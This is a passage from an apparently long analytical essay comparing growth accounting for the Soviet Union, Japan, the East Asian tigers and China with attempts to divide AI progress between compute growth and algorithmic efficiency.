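With an elasticity of 1, TFP growth falls by 3 points. With an elasticity of 0.4 it doesn't fall at all, and the whole slowdown comes from capital, which grew more slowly and added less and less. The output and capital figures are the same in both cases. (In these figures most of the fall in TFP growth under Cobb-Douglas happens between the 1950s and the 1960s, whereas Ofer's accounts put it after 1970. Allen's objection about timing therefore depends partly on whose accounts are right.)

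Allen shows how the low elasticity could explain both the fast growth and the slowdown. He first supposes that σ is 0, so every unit of output needs fixed amounts of capital and labour. In 1928 the Soviet Union had far more rural workers than it had machines for them to use. Each new factory gave some of them productive work, so output grew as fast as capital, without diminishing returns.

Eventually the surplus workers ran out. Production required capital and labour in fixed proportions, so from then on additional machines produced nothing, with no one free to operate them.

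With an elasticity of 0.4 the corner is rounded, so the slowdown takes a decade or two. Allen simulated this case year by year from 1928, using Weitzman's parameters:

1. He calculated output from the CES function, with the population standing in for the labour force.
2. He multiplied output by the actual share that the country invested that year.
3. He subtracted 3% of the old capital stock for wear and tear, added the new investment, and repeated the calculation for the next year.

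The simulation skips 1940 to 1948 because output was about the same in both years. The simulated economy grows very fast under Stalin, passes the corner in the 1960s and then slows. Its output per person in 1989 is within 10% of the actual figure.

This simulation has no technical progress, because Allen held A, the productivity term, at its 1928 value for all 61 years. Economists can therefore reproduce roughly the same history with productivity growth that collapses, stays at 1.1%, or is zero from the start, so a close fit is weak evidence for any of these versions.

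There is better evidence that labour was scarce. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12.2% in 1985. In the 1970s, a research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported that 10–12% of new capital stood unused for lack of workers. Popov reports that by the late 1980s the machine-building industry had only 63 workers for every 100 machines.

### The dispute over the elasticity

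The low elasticity has odd implications. According to Ofer, Weitzman's estimates imply that capital earned 80% of the income from Soviet industry in 1950 and 27% in 1978. Bergson calculated an implied return on capital of 38% to 199% in 1950 and 6% by 1969. Ofer would expect some fall, but not such a sharp one. Harrison finds the implied early returns implausible.

A more basic difficulty is that it is hard to tell from a regression on Soviet data whether growth slowed because of a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor or because technical progress slowed. Capital per worker rose in every postwar decade, so it was rising during any slowdown in technical progress. Weitzman conceded in 1983 that "without further information we do not know how to decide" between the two explanations on statistical grounds.

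Easterly and Fischer estimated a separate rate of technical progress for each decade. They found that the rates barely differed and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was 0.37. After accounting for investment and schooling, they also found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. Soviet capital had grown faster than output, but the same was true in Japan and South Korea. They concluded that the Soviet Union did worse because it was less able to replace labour with capital.

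Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found an error in the regression. When the rate of technical progress changed at the start of a decade, the level of technology jumped too, although only its later growth should have changed. Suppose technology improves 3% a year in the 1950s and 1% a year in the 1960s. If the formula applies the new rate to all the years since 1950, technology immediately drops from 35% above its 1950 level to 11% above it. Soviet output shows no such drop, so a regression of this kind fits best when the rates for all the decades are nearly equal, and it then has to explain the slowdown by a low elasticity.

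Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, sets out the estimates before and after the correction, with technical progress in percent a year:

| | Elasticity | 1950–59 | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly and Fischer | 0.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Beare's correction | 0.75 | 2.9 | 1.35 | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The correction doubles the elasticity and brings back the fall in productivity growth, but it also makes the estimates much less certain. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare concluded that technical progress had probably been slowing, but that the data provide almost no information about the elasticity.

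In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) called Beare's criticism "both valid and helpful". They fitted a modified model that lets the rate of technical progress change smoothly, and again found a low elasticity. But Saul notes that productivity growth also declines strongly in this version, so Easterly and Fischer gave up the claim that productivity had grown at a constant rate.

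The estimated elasticity also depends on the data. When Saul repeated the estimation with output and labour figures from the Conference Board, a business research organisation, the elasticity was 0.69, compared with 0.37 to 0.40 with the CIA's figures.

Productivity growth probably did slow. Beare's estimates and the reply both show a slowdown. Bergson's later calculations also show one. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, TFP growth outside most services falls from 1.4% a year in the 1950s to 0.5% in the early 1970s, a much smaller fall than he found with an elasticity of 1. Low substitution may explain some of the slowdown, but nobody has shown how much.

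Accounts of AI progress have a similar weakness, because the capability equation gives compute a fixed weight. If additional compute began to add less capability, the equation would show algorithmic efficiency improving more slowly, even if researchers were inventing better methods as fast as before.

### Wasted investment and diverted research

Allen thinks that the low Soviet elasticity is an illusion, and his main evidence is Japan. In 1950 output per person was $2,834 in the Soviet Union and $1,873 in Japan, in 1991 dollars. The Soviet Union was investing 22% of its output and Japan 17%. By 1989 these shares had risen to 35% and 38%, but output per person was $7,078 in the Soviet Union and $17,757 in Japan, which by then had almost twice as much capital per person. If piling up capital had been enough to stop Soviet growth, it should have stopped Japan's at a much lower income. (Japan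 did slow down too, but only after it had become far richer.)

Allen also argues that an elasticity of 0.4 is unusually low, since estimates for Japan and other rich economies are around 1 or higher. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2001. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two weaknesses in the studies' methods. So 0.4 may be fairly normal. But if Japan's elasticity was equally low, a low elasticity can't explain why Japan did so much better, so Allen still has reason to look for another cause.

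His explanation is that the planners wasted the investment. The usual way of estimating a production function assumes that firms minimise costs, which Soviet enterprises had little reason to do. If planners pour money into projects that yield almost nothing, recorded capital rises quickly while output barely moves, and a regression will make capital look like a poor substitute for labour.

The waste should then vary between industries according to how the planners invested, and Allen finds that it did. Electricity generation did fairly well. From 1975 to 1985 its capital grew 1.7 times and its output 1.5 times, and its TFP rose 8%. In iron and steel, capital rose 55% and employment 9%, but output rose only 10% and TFP fell 12%. The steel industry had put a much larger share of its investment into rebuilding and enlarging existing plants, 60% in 1970 compared with 20% in electricity. In the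 following decade the shares rose to 80% and 34%.

In the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union built eight large steel mills on open sites, and these supplied five-eighths of the growth in steel output up to 1980. Japan, the world's most efficient producer, did much the same with nine mills on the coast. But Soviet planners then turned to modernising old plants, many of them cramped and too small to be efficient. Gosplan's own studies found that adding capacity at an old plant cost 55% more than at a new site. Modernisation did not save labour either. Plants in the Russian Republic that received such investment in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18%.

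Popov blames nearly the opposite mistake, arguing that planners spent too much on new capacity and too little on replacing worn-out equipment. Soviet industry retired only 2–3% of its capital a year in the 1980s, compared with 4–5% in American manufacturing, and the share of equipment more than 20 years old rose from 8% in 1970 to 14% in 1989. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Allen's figures for rebuilding include the expansion of existing plants. In both accounts, planners kept old equipment running while they added new machines, so old and new machines competed for the same workers. Labour was scarce, but planners could have eased the shortage by closing old factories.

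Siberia also absorbed a great deal of investment. As the mines and oil fields west of the Urals ran down, planners moved to remote deposits that cost much more to exploit. Between 1975 and 1985 the coal industry's capital rose 62% and its workforce by a quarter, but output rose only 4%. In oil, capital grew 2.4 times and TFP fell 21%. (Allen writes that oil output also fell 21%, but his own TFP figure implies a rise of about 20%.)

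Some of the slowdown came from ordinary diminishing returns, because easily reached minerals were scarce. Allen argues that the planners had ways to avoid this. Japan bought its raw materials wherever they were cheapest, while the Soviet Union tried to produce almost everything itself. The Soviet Union also used about twice as much energy per dollar of output as the rich-country average in 1980, and most of its factories, farms and homes had no meters to measure their energy use.

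Allen reverses the usual account, which blames bad incentives. He says that managers carried out the plans, but the plans themselves were foolish. His own evidence points to problems with incentives as well as planning. The rebuilt steel plants took on extra workers because planners could not tell how many they needed, and managers wanted spare labour and capital to meet future targets.

Waste is also unlikely to explain the whole slowdown. With the weights in Ofer's table, TFP growth would have stayed at 1.5% in the early 1980s only if useful capital had grown 0.2% a year. Measured capital grew 6.3% a year, so nearly all the additions to the capital stock would have had to be worthless.

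Allen therefore adds a second cause, the arms race. The CIA estimated that Soviet defence spending rose from 12% of output in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s. Investing the entire increase instead would have raised the investment share only from 36% to 40%, so Allen doubts that the money itself mattered much. He thinks the damage came from moving scientists and engineers into military work. The number of new technologies the country brought into use each year fell between the 1960s and 1985, and the economist Vladimir Kontorovich argued that most of the fall was in civilian technologies.

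Easterly and Fischer found only tentative evidence that defence spending contributed to the slowdown. According to the blog Nintil, they also argued that civilian research and development grew substantially between 1959 and 1984. Both findings about research could be correct if civilian researchers were getting fewer usable results from more money, but failing innovation would then again explain the slowdown, with or without the arms race.

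Harrison adds a cause that the production functions leave out. Much of the growth of the 1950s was recovery from the Second World War, and Soviet output did not return to its prewar growth trend until the 1970s. Growth was bound to slow as output approached that trend, whatever the planners did. Harrison thinks this could account for all of the slowdown up to about 1973, but not for the much sharper one that followed. Forecasters who extended the growth rates of the 1950s were therefore treating the growth rate of a recovery as the Soviet economy's normal rate.

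## Japan, the East Asian tigers and China after fast growth

A poor country can grow fast because it is poor. Its companies can buy machines that richer countries have already designed, copy methods that already work, and hire people from farms where they produce little. Economists call this catch-up growth. It slows down even if nobody makes a mistake, because these opportunities shrink as the country gets richer. Once the country's best factories use the best existing methods, they can improve only by inventing new ones, as the leading countries do.

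A simple way to write this is

g_F − g_L = c·ln(y_L / y_F)

where g_F and g_L are the growth rates of output per head in the follower and the leader, y_F and y_L are the levels, and c is the speed of catch-up. If c is 0.06, a follower with a quarter of the leader's output per head grows 8.3 percentage points faster than the leader. At half the leader's level it grows 4.2 points faster, and at 80% only 1.3 points faster. The overtaking forecasts of the 1950s and 1970s treated the left-hand side as a constant. In this formula it shrinks towards zero, so the follower never overtakes.

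Japan fits the formula well until the early 1990s. Working back from the growth rates that Krugman gives, Japan's output per head was about 34% of the American level in 1963. It was 55% in 1973 and 83% in 1992. Measured in logarithms, Japan closed about 6% of the remaining gap each year, both before 1973 and after. A forecaster in 1973 who fitted the formula to the previous ten years would have predicted 82% for 1992, whereas extending the old growth rates gives 136%. (This is easier to do in hindsight. The forecaster would also have had to assume that the American level was the ceiling, which was not obvious in 1973.)

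Japan also differed from the Soviet Union in how fast its efficiency grew. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994) lists estimates of postwar TFP growth for eight rich countries. Japan comes first, at 4.1% a year from 1952 to 1973, compared with 1.4% for the United States. Ofer's accounts give roughly 1.5% for the Soviet Union. Japan invested heavily too, but rising efficiency kept up the return on that investment. Its growth slowed as it got close to the leader, while the Soviet Union stopped catching up when it was still far behind.

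The difference would have been harder to see in 1960. Popov points out that growth accounting for the Soviet Union in the 1950s looks much like that for Japan from the 1950s to the 1970s, or for Korea and Taiwan from the 1960s to the 1980s. In every case capital grew faster than output, and TFP rose markedly. The Soviet Union kept this up for one decade and the East Asian countries for three or four. A forecaster with good growth accounts for a single decade could not have told from them which of these countries was about to slow.

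### Why Japan fell back in the 1990s

Catch-up can't explain why Japan fell further behind the United States in the 1990s. Hayashi and Prescott (2000), in *The 1990s in Japan*, put Japan's output per head at 86% of the American level in 1991 and 74% in 1999. If Japan had kept closing the gap at its old speed, it would have reached about 91%.

They trace the slump to two changes. TFP had grown 2.0% a year from 1984 to 1991, and after that it grew only 0.3%. Japanese people also began to work less. A 1988 law called for cutting the working week from 44 hours to 40, with subsidies for firms that made the change, and by about 1993 most of the economy had done it. Hayashi and Prescott use the production function

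y = A·h·F(k, e)

where y is output per person of working age, A is TFP, h is the length of the working week, k is capital per person and e is the share of people employed. Since h multiplies everything else, a 9% shorter week means 9% less output from the same people and machines. Over five years that takes nearly 2 percentage points a year off growth. Unlike the fall in productivity, this part of the slowdown bought something, namely more free time.

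Hayashi and Prescott then fitted a standard growth model to data from 1984 to 1988 and fed in the actual figures for TFP, hours and government purchases. The model predicted that capital would grow relative to output and that its return would fall. Capital did rise, from 1.7 times annual output in 1991 to 2.2 times in 1998, and the after-tax return on corporate capital fell from 6% to less than 3%. This resembles Krugman's bulldozer example, though Japan had been raising its efficiency quickly until a few years before. Hayashi and Prescott could not explain why productivity had stalled, and called it the only puzzle left.

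The rival explanation starts with the financial crash. Japanese land and share prices soared in the late 1980s and then collapsed, leaving banks with bad loans, and they lent less. Horioka (2006), in *The Causes of Japan's 'Lost Decade'*, finds that growth fell from 3.9% a year in 1980–91 to 1.1% in 1991–2003. Private investment accounts for 68% of that fall, having gone from growing about 6% a year to shrinking by 0.6% a year. Horioka lists several reasons from earlier studies, including scarce credit, excess factories built during the boom, and too little government stimulus. He concludes that weak demand, and misguided policy in particular, probably did more damage than anything on the supply side.

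Hayashi and Prescott have good evidence against the credit part of this story. Firms funded investment by using retained profits, selling land and drawing down their financial assets. Small firms depended most on banks, but even they held cash and securities worth about 40% of their capital. In fiscal year 1998, when bank lending fell most sharply, firms added to their financial assets. It seems they had the money to invest but didn't want to.

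But a firm without enough customers doesn't want to invest either, so this evidence doesn't rule out weak demand. Growth accounting doesn't help much, because in a slump machines stand idle and workers have too little to do, but statisticians still count the machines in full, so the residual falls as if technology had got worse. Conversely, if productivity really has stalled, firms see fewer good projects and cut investment, which shows up in Horioka's table as weak spending. The length of the slump is some evidence of a productivity problem, since shortages of demand usually end sooner.

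In 1994 Krugman thought that Japan's recession would soon end, if it had not already, and that a vigorous recovery would probably follow, but it did not. He also thought that Japanese efficiency was gaining on American efficiency "at a snail's pace, if at all", and that Japan might never catch up in income per head. This was a much better forecast than those of the 1970s, but it was still too optimistic for the rest of the 1990s. Even so, Japan's growth only slowed. CEPR's *What's In a Lost Decade?* (2018) reports that Japan's output per head grew 5% between 1992 and 1999, whereas Latin America's fell 9% in the first three years of its own lost decade, the 1980s.

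### Whether the tigers grew by inputs alone

In 1994 Krugman was mainly challenging the reputation of the four "tigers", Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. He thought that they, not Japan, were repeating the Soviet experience.

Singapore was Krugman's main example. From 1966 to 1990 its output grew 8.5% a year and its output per head 6.6%. Over the same period the share of the population with a job rose from 27% to 51%, which added 2.6 points a year to growth per head. Investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. More than half of the workers had no formal education in 1966, and by 1990 two-thirds had completed secondary school. Krugman argued that a country can make each of these changes only once. The share of people with jobs can't double again from 51%, and investing 70% of output would be ridiculous.

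His figures came from Young, who had spent years assembling growth accounts for the four economies, in part from thousands of pages of unpublished census tables. These are Young's results, in percent a year:

| | Output | Capital | Labour, including schooling | Weight of labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 1.9 |
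| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 0.47 | −0.3 |

(The figures for Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.)

Only Singapore grew by inputs alone. Total factor productivity (TFP) in the other three tigers grew about as fast as it did in Britain or Brazil after the war, and Young himself concluded that productivity growth in the tigers was neither particularly low nor particularly high, with the possible exception of Singapore. TFP growth also rose in Korea, from about 1% a year in the 1970s to 2.5% in the 1980s, and in Taiwan, from 1.5% to 2.5%, whereas in the Soviet Union it had been slowing.

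The economists Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau made a stronger claim. In the passage that Krugman quotes, they write that the hypothesis of no technical progress since the war "cannot be rejected" for any of the four. This doesn't show that there was none, because the data may be too noisy to distinguish zero from 2% a year, which would raise output by almost two-thirds over 25 years.

Hong Kong and Singapore are useful to compare because they had similar histories and economic structures. Young's earlier paper, *A Tale of Two Cities*, attributes more than two-thirds of Hong Kong's growth in output per head in the 1970s and 1980s to total factor productivity (TFP), and almost none of Singapore's. Singapore accumulated far more capital and schooling, and its government steered the economy into technologically advanced industries, but Hong Kong did about as well with much less investment.

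### The replies to Young

Young's estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in Singapore depends heavily on the weight given to capital. Young uses 53%, because workers received only 47% of income. With a weight of one third, which economists often use for rich countries, the same output and input figures give TFP growth of about 0.9% a year.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, avoided the capital figures altogether by looking at what capital and labour earned. If all output goes to someone as income, then Y = r·K + w·L, where r is the return on capital and w is the wage. Writing this in growth rates and subtracting the growth of inputs leaves

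g_A = α·g_r + (1−α)·g_w

So TFP growth also equals the weighted sum of growth in returns to capital and growth in wages. If a country grows only by adding capital, wages rise but returns fall, and the weighted changes cancel out.

Market data on the return to capital provide a check on Young's result. In his figures, Singapore's capital grew 3 percentage points a year faster than its output for 24 years. If capital's share of income was steady, its return should have fallen by half. Hsieh found that the return in market data had stayed constant. On that basis, Singapore's TFP grew 1.8% a year instead of falling 0.5%, according to Fernald and Neiman's (2011) comparison for roughly 1970 to 1990. Taiwan's estimate rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, while those for Korea and Hong Kong hardly changed.

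Fernald and Neiman then worked out why the two methods gave different results for Singapore. The government gave some firms, especially foreign ones, cheap capital and tax breaks. Hsieh's data on the cost of capital covered only the firms without these favours, so they missed the growing subsidies. Monopoly profits were also shrinking, and Young's method had counted those profits as part of the return on capital. After allowing for both, Fernald and Neiman found that technology in Singapore had got slightly worse overall, which is close to Young's result. The favoured firms' output grew nearly 10% a year for two decades while their technology declined. The other firms grew about 6% a year, and their technology improved.

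Michael Sarel, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found much higher TFP growth in many East Asian countries than Krugman had quoted, according to The National Interest's *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?* In his Singapore lecture *East Asia*, Bhagwati (2000) argued that growth accounts credit much new technology to capital because it arrives inside imported machines. He also thought Krugman had overlooked the hard question of why firms found it worth investing so much for so long. His answer was that the tigers' firms exported to the whole world, so they didn't run out of customers as they soon would have by selling only to a poor home market.

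Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, rejected the view that Asia's growth came from sweat and sacrifice. Yasuba argued that much of the rise in employment came from an increase in the share of people of working age, which required no special effort. Yasuba also noted that Singapore passed the United States in income per head in 1997, and took this to refute Krugman.

Singapore's growth refutes less of Krugman's argument than Yasuba thought. If output per worker is the same, a country where 51% of people have jobs produces almost twice as much per head as one where 27% do. With a great deal more capital and schooling as well, a country can become richer than the United States without any growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Krugman's argument was about how long fast growth could last, but people who heard that Singapore was an "economic twin" of Stalin's Soviet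 Union could reasonably have expected it to end up poorer than America.

### How growth in the tigers turned out

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, collected every period since 1950 in which a country's output per head grew more than 6% a year for at least eight years. Japan and three of the tigers are on the list. The last column adds Young's figures for TFP growth, which cover somewhat different years.

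| | Fast period | Growth per head | Growth per head in the next period | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 7.9% | 4.2% | −0.3% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

All four countries slowed to growth of between 3.4% and 4.4% a year. Japan slowed the most, and Singapore kept growing faster than Japan or Taiwan. If TFP growth determined how well a country did afterwards, Japan should have come first and Singapore last. Four countries are too few to prove much, but they don't support the idea that economists could have used TFP growth to rank these countries by how badly they would slow.

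Singapore managed this partly by finding more inputs. Its investment share levelled off at around 40%, but better-educated and more experienced workers took over as a source of growth. Young's measure of labour input, which counts schooling, grew 3.3% a year in the late 1960s, 5.8% in the 1970s and 6.6% in the 1980s. Krugman was right that none of these increases could continue forever, but they lasted longer than his comparison with the Soviet Union suggested.

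He predicted that Singapore was "unlikely to achieve future growth rates comparable to those of the past". Growth per head did not return to 6.6%, so he was right. But by Pritchett and Summers's dating, Singapore had slowed in 1980, fourteen years before he wrote. It then grew 4.2% a year, without slowing again, until their data ended in 2010.

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 gave Krugman a reputation for foresight that Bhagwati thought he did not deserve. Diminishing returns should have slowed growth gradually, but the crisis was a sudden crash after years with no downward trend. Bhagwati also doubted that predicting an eventual slowdown deserves much credit. Economists used to joke that they could safely predict a devaluation if they did not name the year, and everyone already knows that diminishing returns will set in some day.

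Optimists who gave numbers fared worse. After a poor 1996 for the region, The National Interest predicted growth of 6–9% a year for the larger economies of Southeast Asia and 5–7% for Korea and Taiwan. Output per head grew only 1.9% a year in Thailand after 1995 and 2.1% in Malaysia after 1996, according to Pritchett and Summers's figures. Population growth explains some of the gap, but far from all of it.

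### Regression to the mean

Pritchett and Summers explain these slowdowns without any theory of inputs. Their starting point is that fast growth rarely lasts, whatever its source. They compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next, for up to 142 countries. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36, so growth in one decade explained only 6% to 13% of the differences between countries in the next. With two decades in between, it explained 2% or less.

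They turned this into a forecasting rule. In its simplest form, with figures from the most recent decades, it is

growth in the next decade = 2.3% + 0.205 × growth in the last decade

China's output per head grew 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, so the rule predicts 4.3%. Extending the trend means using a coefficient of 1 on past growth, while ignoring the past means using 0. The data support a coefficient of around 0.2 to 0.4, which is closer to ignoring the past.

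Of the 28 fast periods listed, 21 had ended by 2010. Only two ended because growth sped up further, in Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. The median period lasted nine years, just above the method's minimum of eight, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%, about the world average. Many of the slowdowns were abrupt. Brazil's output per head grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly grew for 22 years, which Pritchett and Summers say nobody was predicting in 1980.

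Extrapolation sometimes works. Denmark's output per head grew 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate from 1910 to 2010 gives a figure only about 10% too high, which is very close for a forecast a century ahead. (Pritchett and Summers report an error of 1%, but they add only 94 years of growth to the 1910 level.) However, 1.9% is close to the average for all countries, so a forecaster who expected Denmark to return to the average would have given nearly the same answer. Extending a trend is much riskier when the trend is unusually fast.

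Pritchett and Summers give this reason why growth in China and India would slow: "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." They are more confident that it will slow than about when, how or why. This is honest, but it limits how useful the forecast is, because a country's leaders can't fix a cause that the forecaster hasn't named. The method is also hard to apply to AI. Pritchett and Summers could compare China with more than a hundred other countries, and they knew that normal growth was about 2%, but AI has only one history, and no one knows its normal rate of progress.

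### China

Krugman was more cautious about China than about the tigers because the evidence was weaker. Officials had recently admitted that foreign investment figures were overstated by up to a factor of six, since Chinese firms invented foreign partners to get tax breaks. Estimates of efficiency growth also depended on the starting year. Growth was large when measured from 1978, when market reforms began, but modest, as in the tigers, when measured from 1964, before the chaos of the Cultural Revolution.

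He started from a World Bank estimate that China's economy was about 40% as large as America's, and assumed that America would grow 2.5% a year. If China grew 10% a year, its economy would be a third larger than America's by 2010. At 7%, which he called more realistic, it would be 82% as large.

These ratios make sense only at purchasing-power prices, which value the same goods equally in both countries. At market exchange rates, China's economy was much smaller. The ratios should therefore be compared with later purchasing-power figures, and in those that Pritchett and Summers use, the United States was still ahead of China in 2011. Krugman's realistic scenario got the order right because two errors partly cancelled. He expected too little growth from too large a base. China did not slow down, and its output per head grew 8.6% a year from 1991 to 2010. At that pace, an economy that started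 at 40% of the American level would have reached about 107% by 2010, even with no population growth, so the starting estimate must have been too high.

Western analysts had the same problem with Soviet output in rubles and dollars. It also affects judgments about whether China has since overtaken the United States. China did so during the 2010s at purchasing-power prices, but still had not by the mid-2020s at market exchange rates.

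Forecasts made at market exchange rates show how easily the predicted date of China's economy overtaking America's can change. Pritchett and Summers start with Chinese output of $8.9 trillion in 2013. The last column of this table assumes an American economy of $17 trillion that grows 2% a year.

| China's growth per head after 2013 | China's output in 2033 | Year China overtakes the United States |
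|---|---|---|
| 9.7% (the 2000–2010 rate) | $60 trillion | 2021 |
| 7% | $36 trillion | 2025 |
| 5.0% for ten years, then 3.3% (regression to the mean) | $21 trillion | Not by 2033 |

In the last row, China reaches about 83% of American output in 2033, by which time it is growing only slightly faster than the United States. Forecasters who cut their assumed growth rate from 9.7% to 7% had to delay their catch-up date by only four years. If they had fully accepted the historical pattern, they might not have predicted a catch-up date at all.

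The regression forecast has done well so far. By China's official statistics, total output grew about 6% a year from 2014 to 2023, or a little over 5.5% per head, including the pandemic. Pritchett and Summers had forecast 5.0% for those ten years. Actual growth was far below the previous decade's 9.7% and well short of 7%. But they had criticised the IMF for expecting too much of China's fast growth to persist, and its forecast of 6.5% a year per head for 2014 to 2018 turned out about right. If the official statistics are right, China has also slowed gradually, avoiding the sudden stop that Pritchett and Summers thought its authoritarian government and heavy state control made more likely.

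### Copying and discovering

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, offers one explanation for the Soviet Union, Japan and China. Centralised systems are good at catching up because someone else has already found out what works, and the planners only have to organise people to do it. At the frontier, nobody knows what will work, so a country needs many people trying different things, including some that the people in charge consider a waste of money.

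The Soviet Union built a planned city for electronics, Zelenograd, but fell further behind Silicon Valley, where engineers could leave a company and start a rival. Japan had private companies, but they worked in close-knit groups that favoured steady improvement. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into better processes rather than new products. When the most important innovations moved to software, Japan was poorly placed to make them. This may answer the puzzle that Hayashi and Prescott left open, because the timing is about right, but it doesn't explain why TFP growth fell so suddenly in 1991.

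Frey thinks China is now making the same mistake. Its government channels credit and contracts to politically reliable companies, and its patent targets for officials have led to large numbers of worthless patents. He also sees a danger in the concentration of the American AI industry. In 2025 he estimated that Microsoft and OpenAI held about 70% of the commercial market for language models, and that Nvidia held about 92% of the market for the specialised chips used to train them. American regulators had earlier forced IBM to sell its software separately from its computers and broken up the telephone company AT&T, which helped new firms build the software industry and the internet. Frey wants governments to protect competition in AI for the same reason.

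This worry about policy seems reasonable, but the comparison with central planning is limited. Unlike a Soviet ministry, which had no rivals, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to have the best model. They also have no leader to copy, although their models learn from text that people wrote.

Later results have weakened Frey's evidence that AI was already stalling. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test that requires working out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. Smaller systems that searched through many possible programs scored over 20%. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released that year. Later models have solved most of its puzzles, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Frey could still be right that larger models alone would not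 have been enough, because developers changed their methods as well as using more computing power.

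## Dividing AI progress between compute and efficiency

Some argue that AI progress could stall as Soviet growth did, because AI progress has also come mainly from more inputs. Researchers can test this premise with growth accounts for AI, as economists did for the Soviet Union. Most of their estimates attribute between a quarter and three-fifths of AI progress to compute, so "mainly" is probably too strong.

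### Estimating efficiency from capability scores

Ho and colleagues describe each model with the equation

C = k·ln F + b

C is the model's capability score, F and k mean the same as before, and b stands for the quality of the methods. A model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute. They estimate the growth of efficiency in four steps:

1. They take families of models that one company trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Three of Meta's Llama families qualify, with four models in each. Within a family b is constant, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k, which averages 0.168.
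2. For each model with a compute estimate, they subtract k·ln F from the capability score, which leaves b.
3. They follow b over time among the models that set capability records, and find that it rose 0.297 a year.
4. They convert this rise into compute. To gain 0.297 with unchanged methods, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, or about 6 times.

So the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. (Ho and colleagues leave out models that learned from the outputs of larger ones, because those models benefit from compute that somebody else spent.)

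By the same figures, record scores rose about 0.55 a year, so better methods supplied 54% of the gain and compute supplied the other 46%, or 0.253 a year. Compute would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year to add that much.

With round numbers, suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold. Growth factors multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms:

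compute's share = ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln 6) = 1.39 / 3.18 = 44%

If efficiency grows only threefold, compute accounts for 56% of progress. Whether progress comes mainly from inputs therefore depends on which plausible rate of efficiency growth is correct.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because k is. Ho and colleagues get a fivefold gain a year using the original Llama family alone, fourfold using Llama 2, and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The last figure is higher because extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so better methods must account for more of the industry's progress. They distrust that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those models set capability records, the central estimate rose to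 ninefold.

The split is less uncertain than this range suggests, because the shares depend on logarithms. If efficiency grew fiftyfold, compute would still supply 26% of the growth in effective compute. But at the bottom of the range, compute would supply all of that growth, and AI progress would resemble Singapore's growth in Young's accounts.

### Compute and methods that improve together

A simpler approach would be to put every model's score, training compute and release date into one regression:

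C = k·ln F + c·t + constant

Here t is the release date in years and c is the yearly gain from better methods. The trouble is that newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Suppose that compute at the frontier grows exactly fourfold a year, so that ln F rises 1.39 a year, while capability rises 0.55. All the regression can establish is that

1.39·k + c = 0.55

Compute explains all the progress if k is 0.4, but better methods explain three-quarters of it if k is 0.1. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and ten more years of the same pattern would not show which is right. Economists had the same problem with the Soviet slowdown, because capital per worker rose in every decade when technical progress might have been slowing.

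In practice the correlation is imperfect, because companies release small models alongside large ones. But it is strong enough that Ho and colleagues preferred to estimate k separately, from models that share a training recipe. The drawback is that their estimate of k for the whole industry comes from twelve models made by one company.

Progress is even harder to divide between compute and efficiency when an improvement's benefit depends on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run but by a factor of four in one 100,000 times larger. If a developer adopts such a method while scaling up, no accounting rule can divide the whole gain between the two.

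Some innovation is even counted as growth in compute. As companies connect more and faster chips, engineers have to keep improving the software that coordinates them, or more of the chips will sit idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers a company that trains larger models than it did a year earlier while achieving the same fraction of its chips' maximum speed. An outsider would record high growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, although the engineers had to work hard to make the extra operations possible. Bhagwati made a similar complaint about imported machines in the East Asian growth accounts.

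### How quickly others catch up

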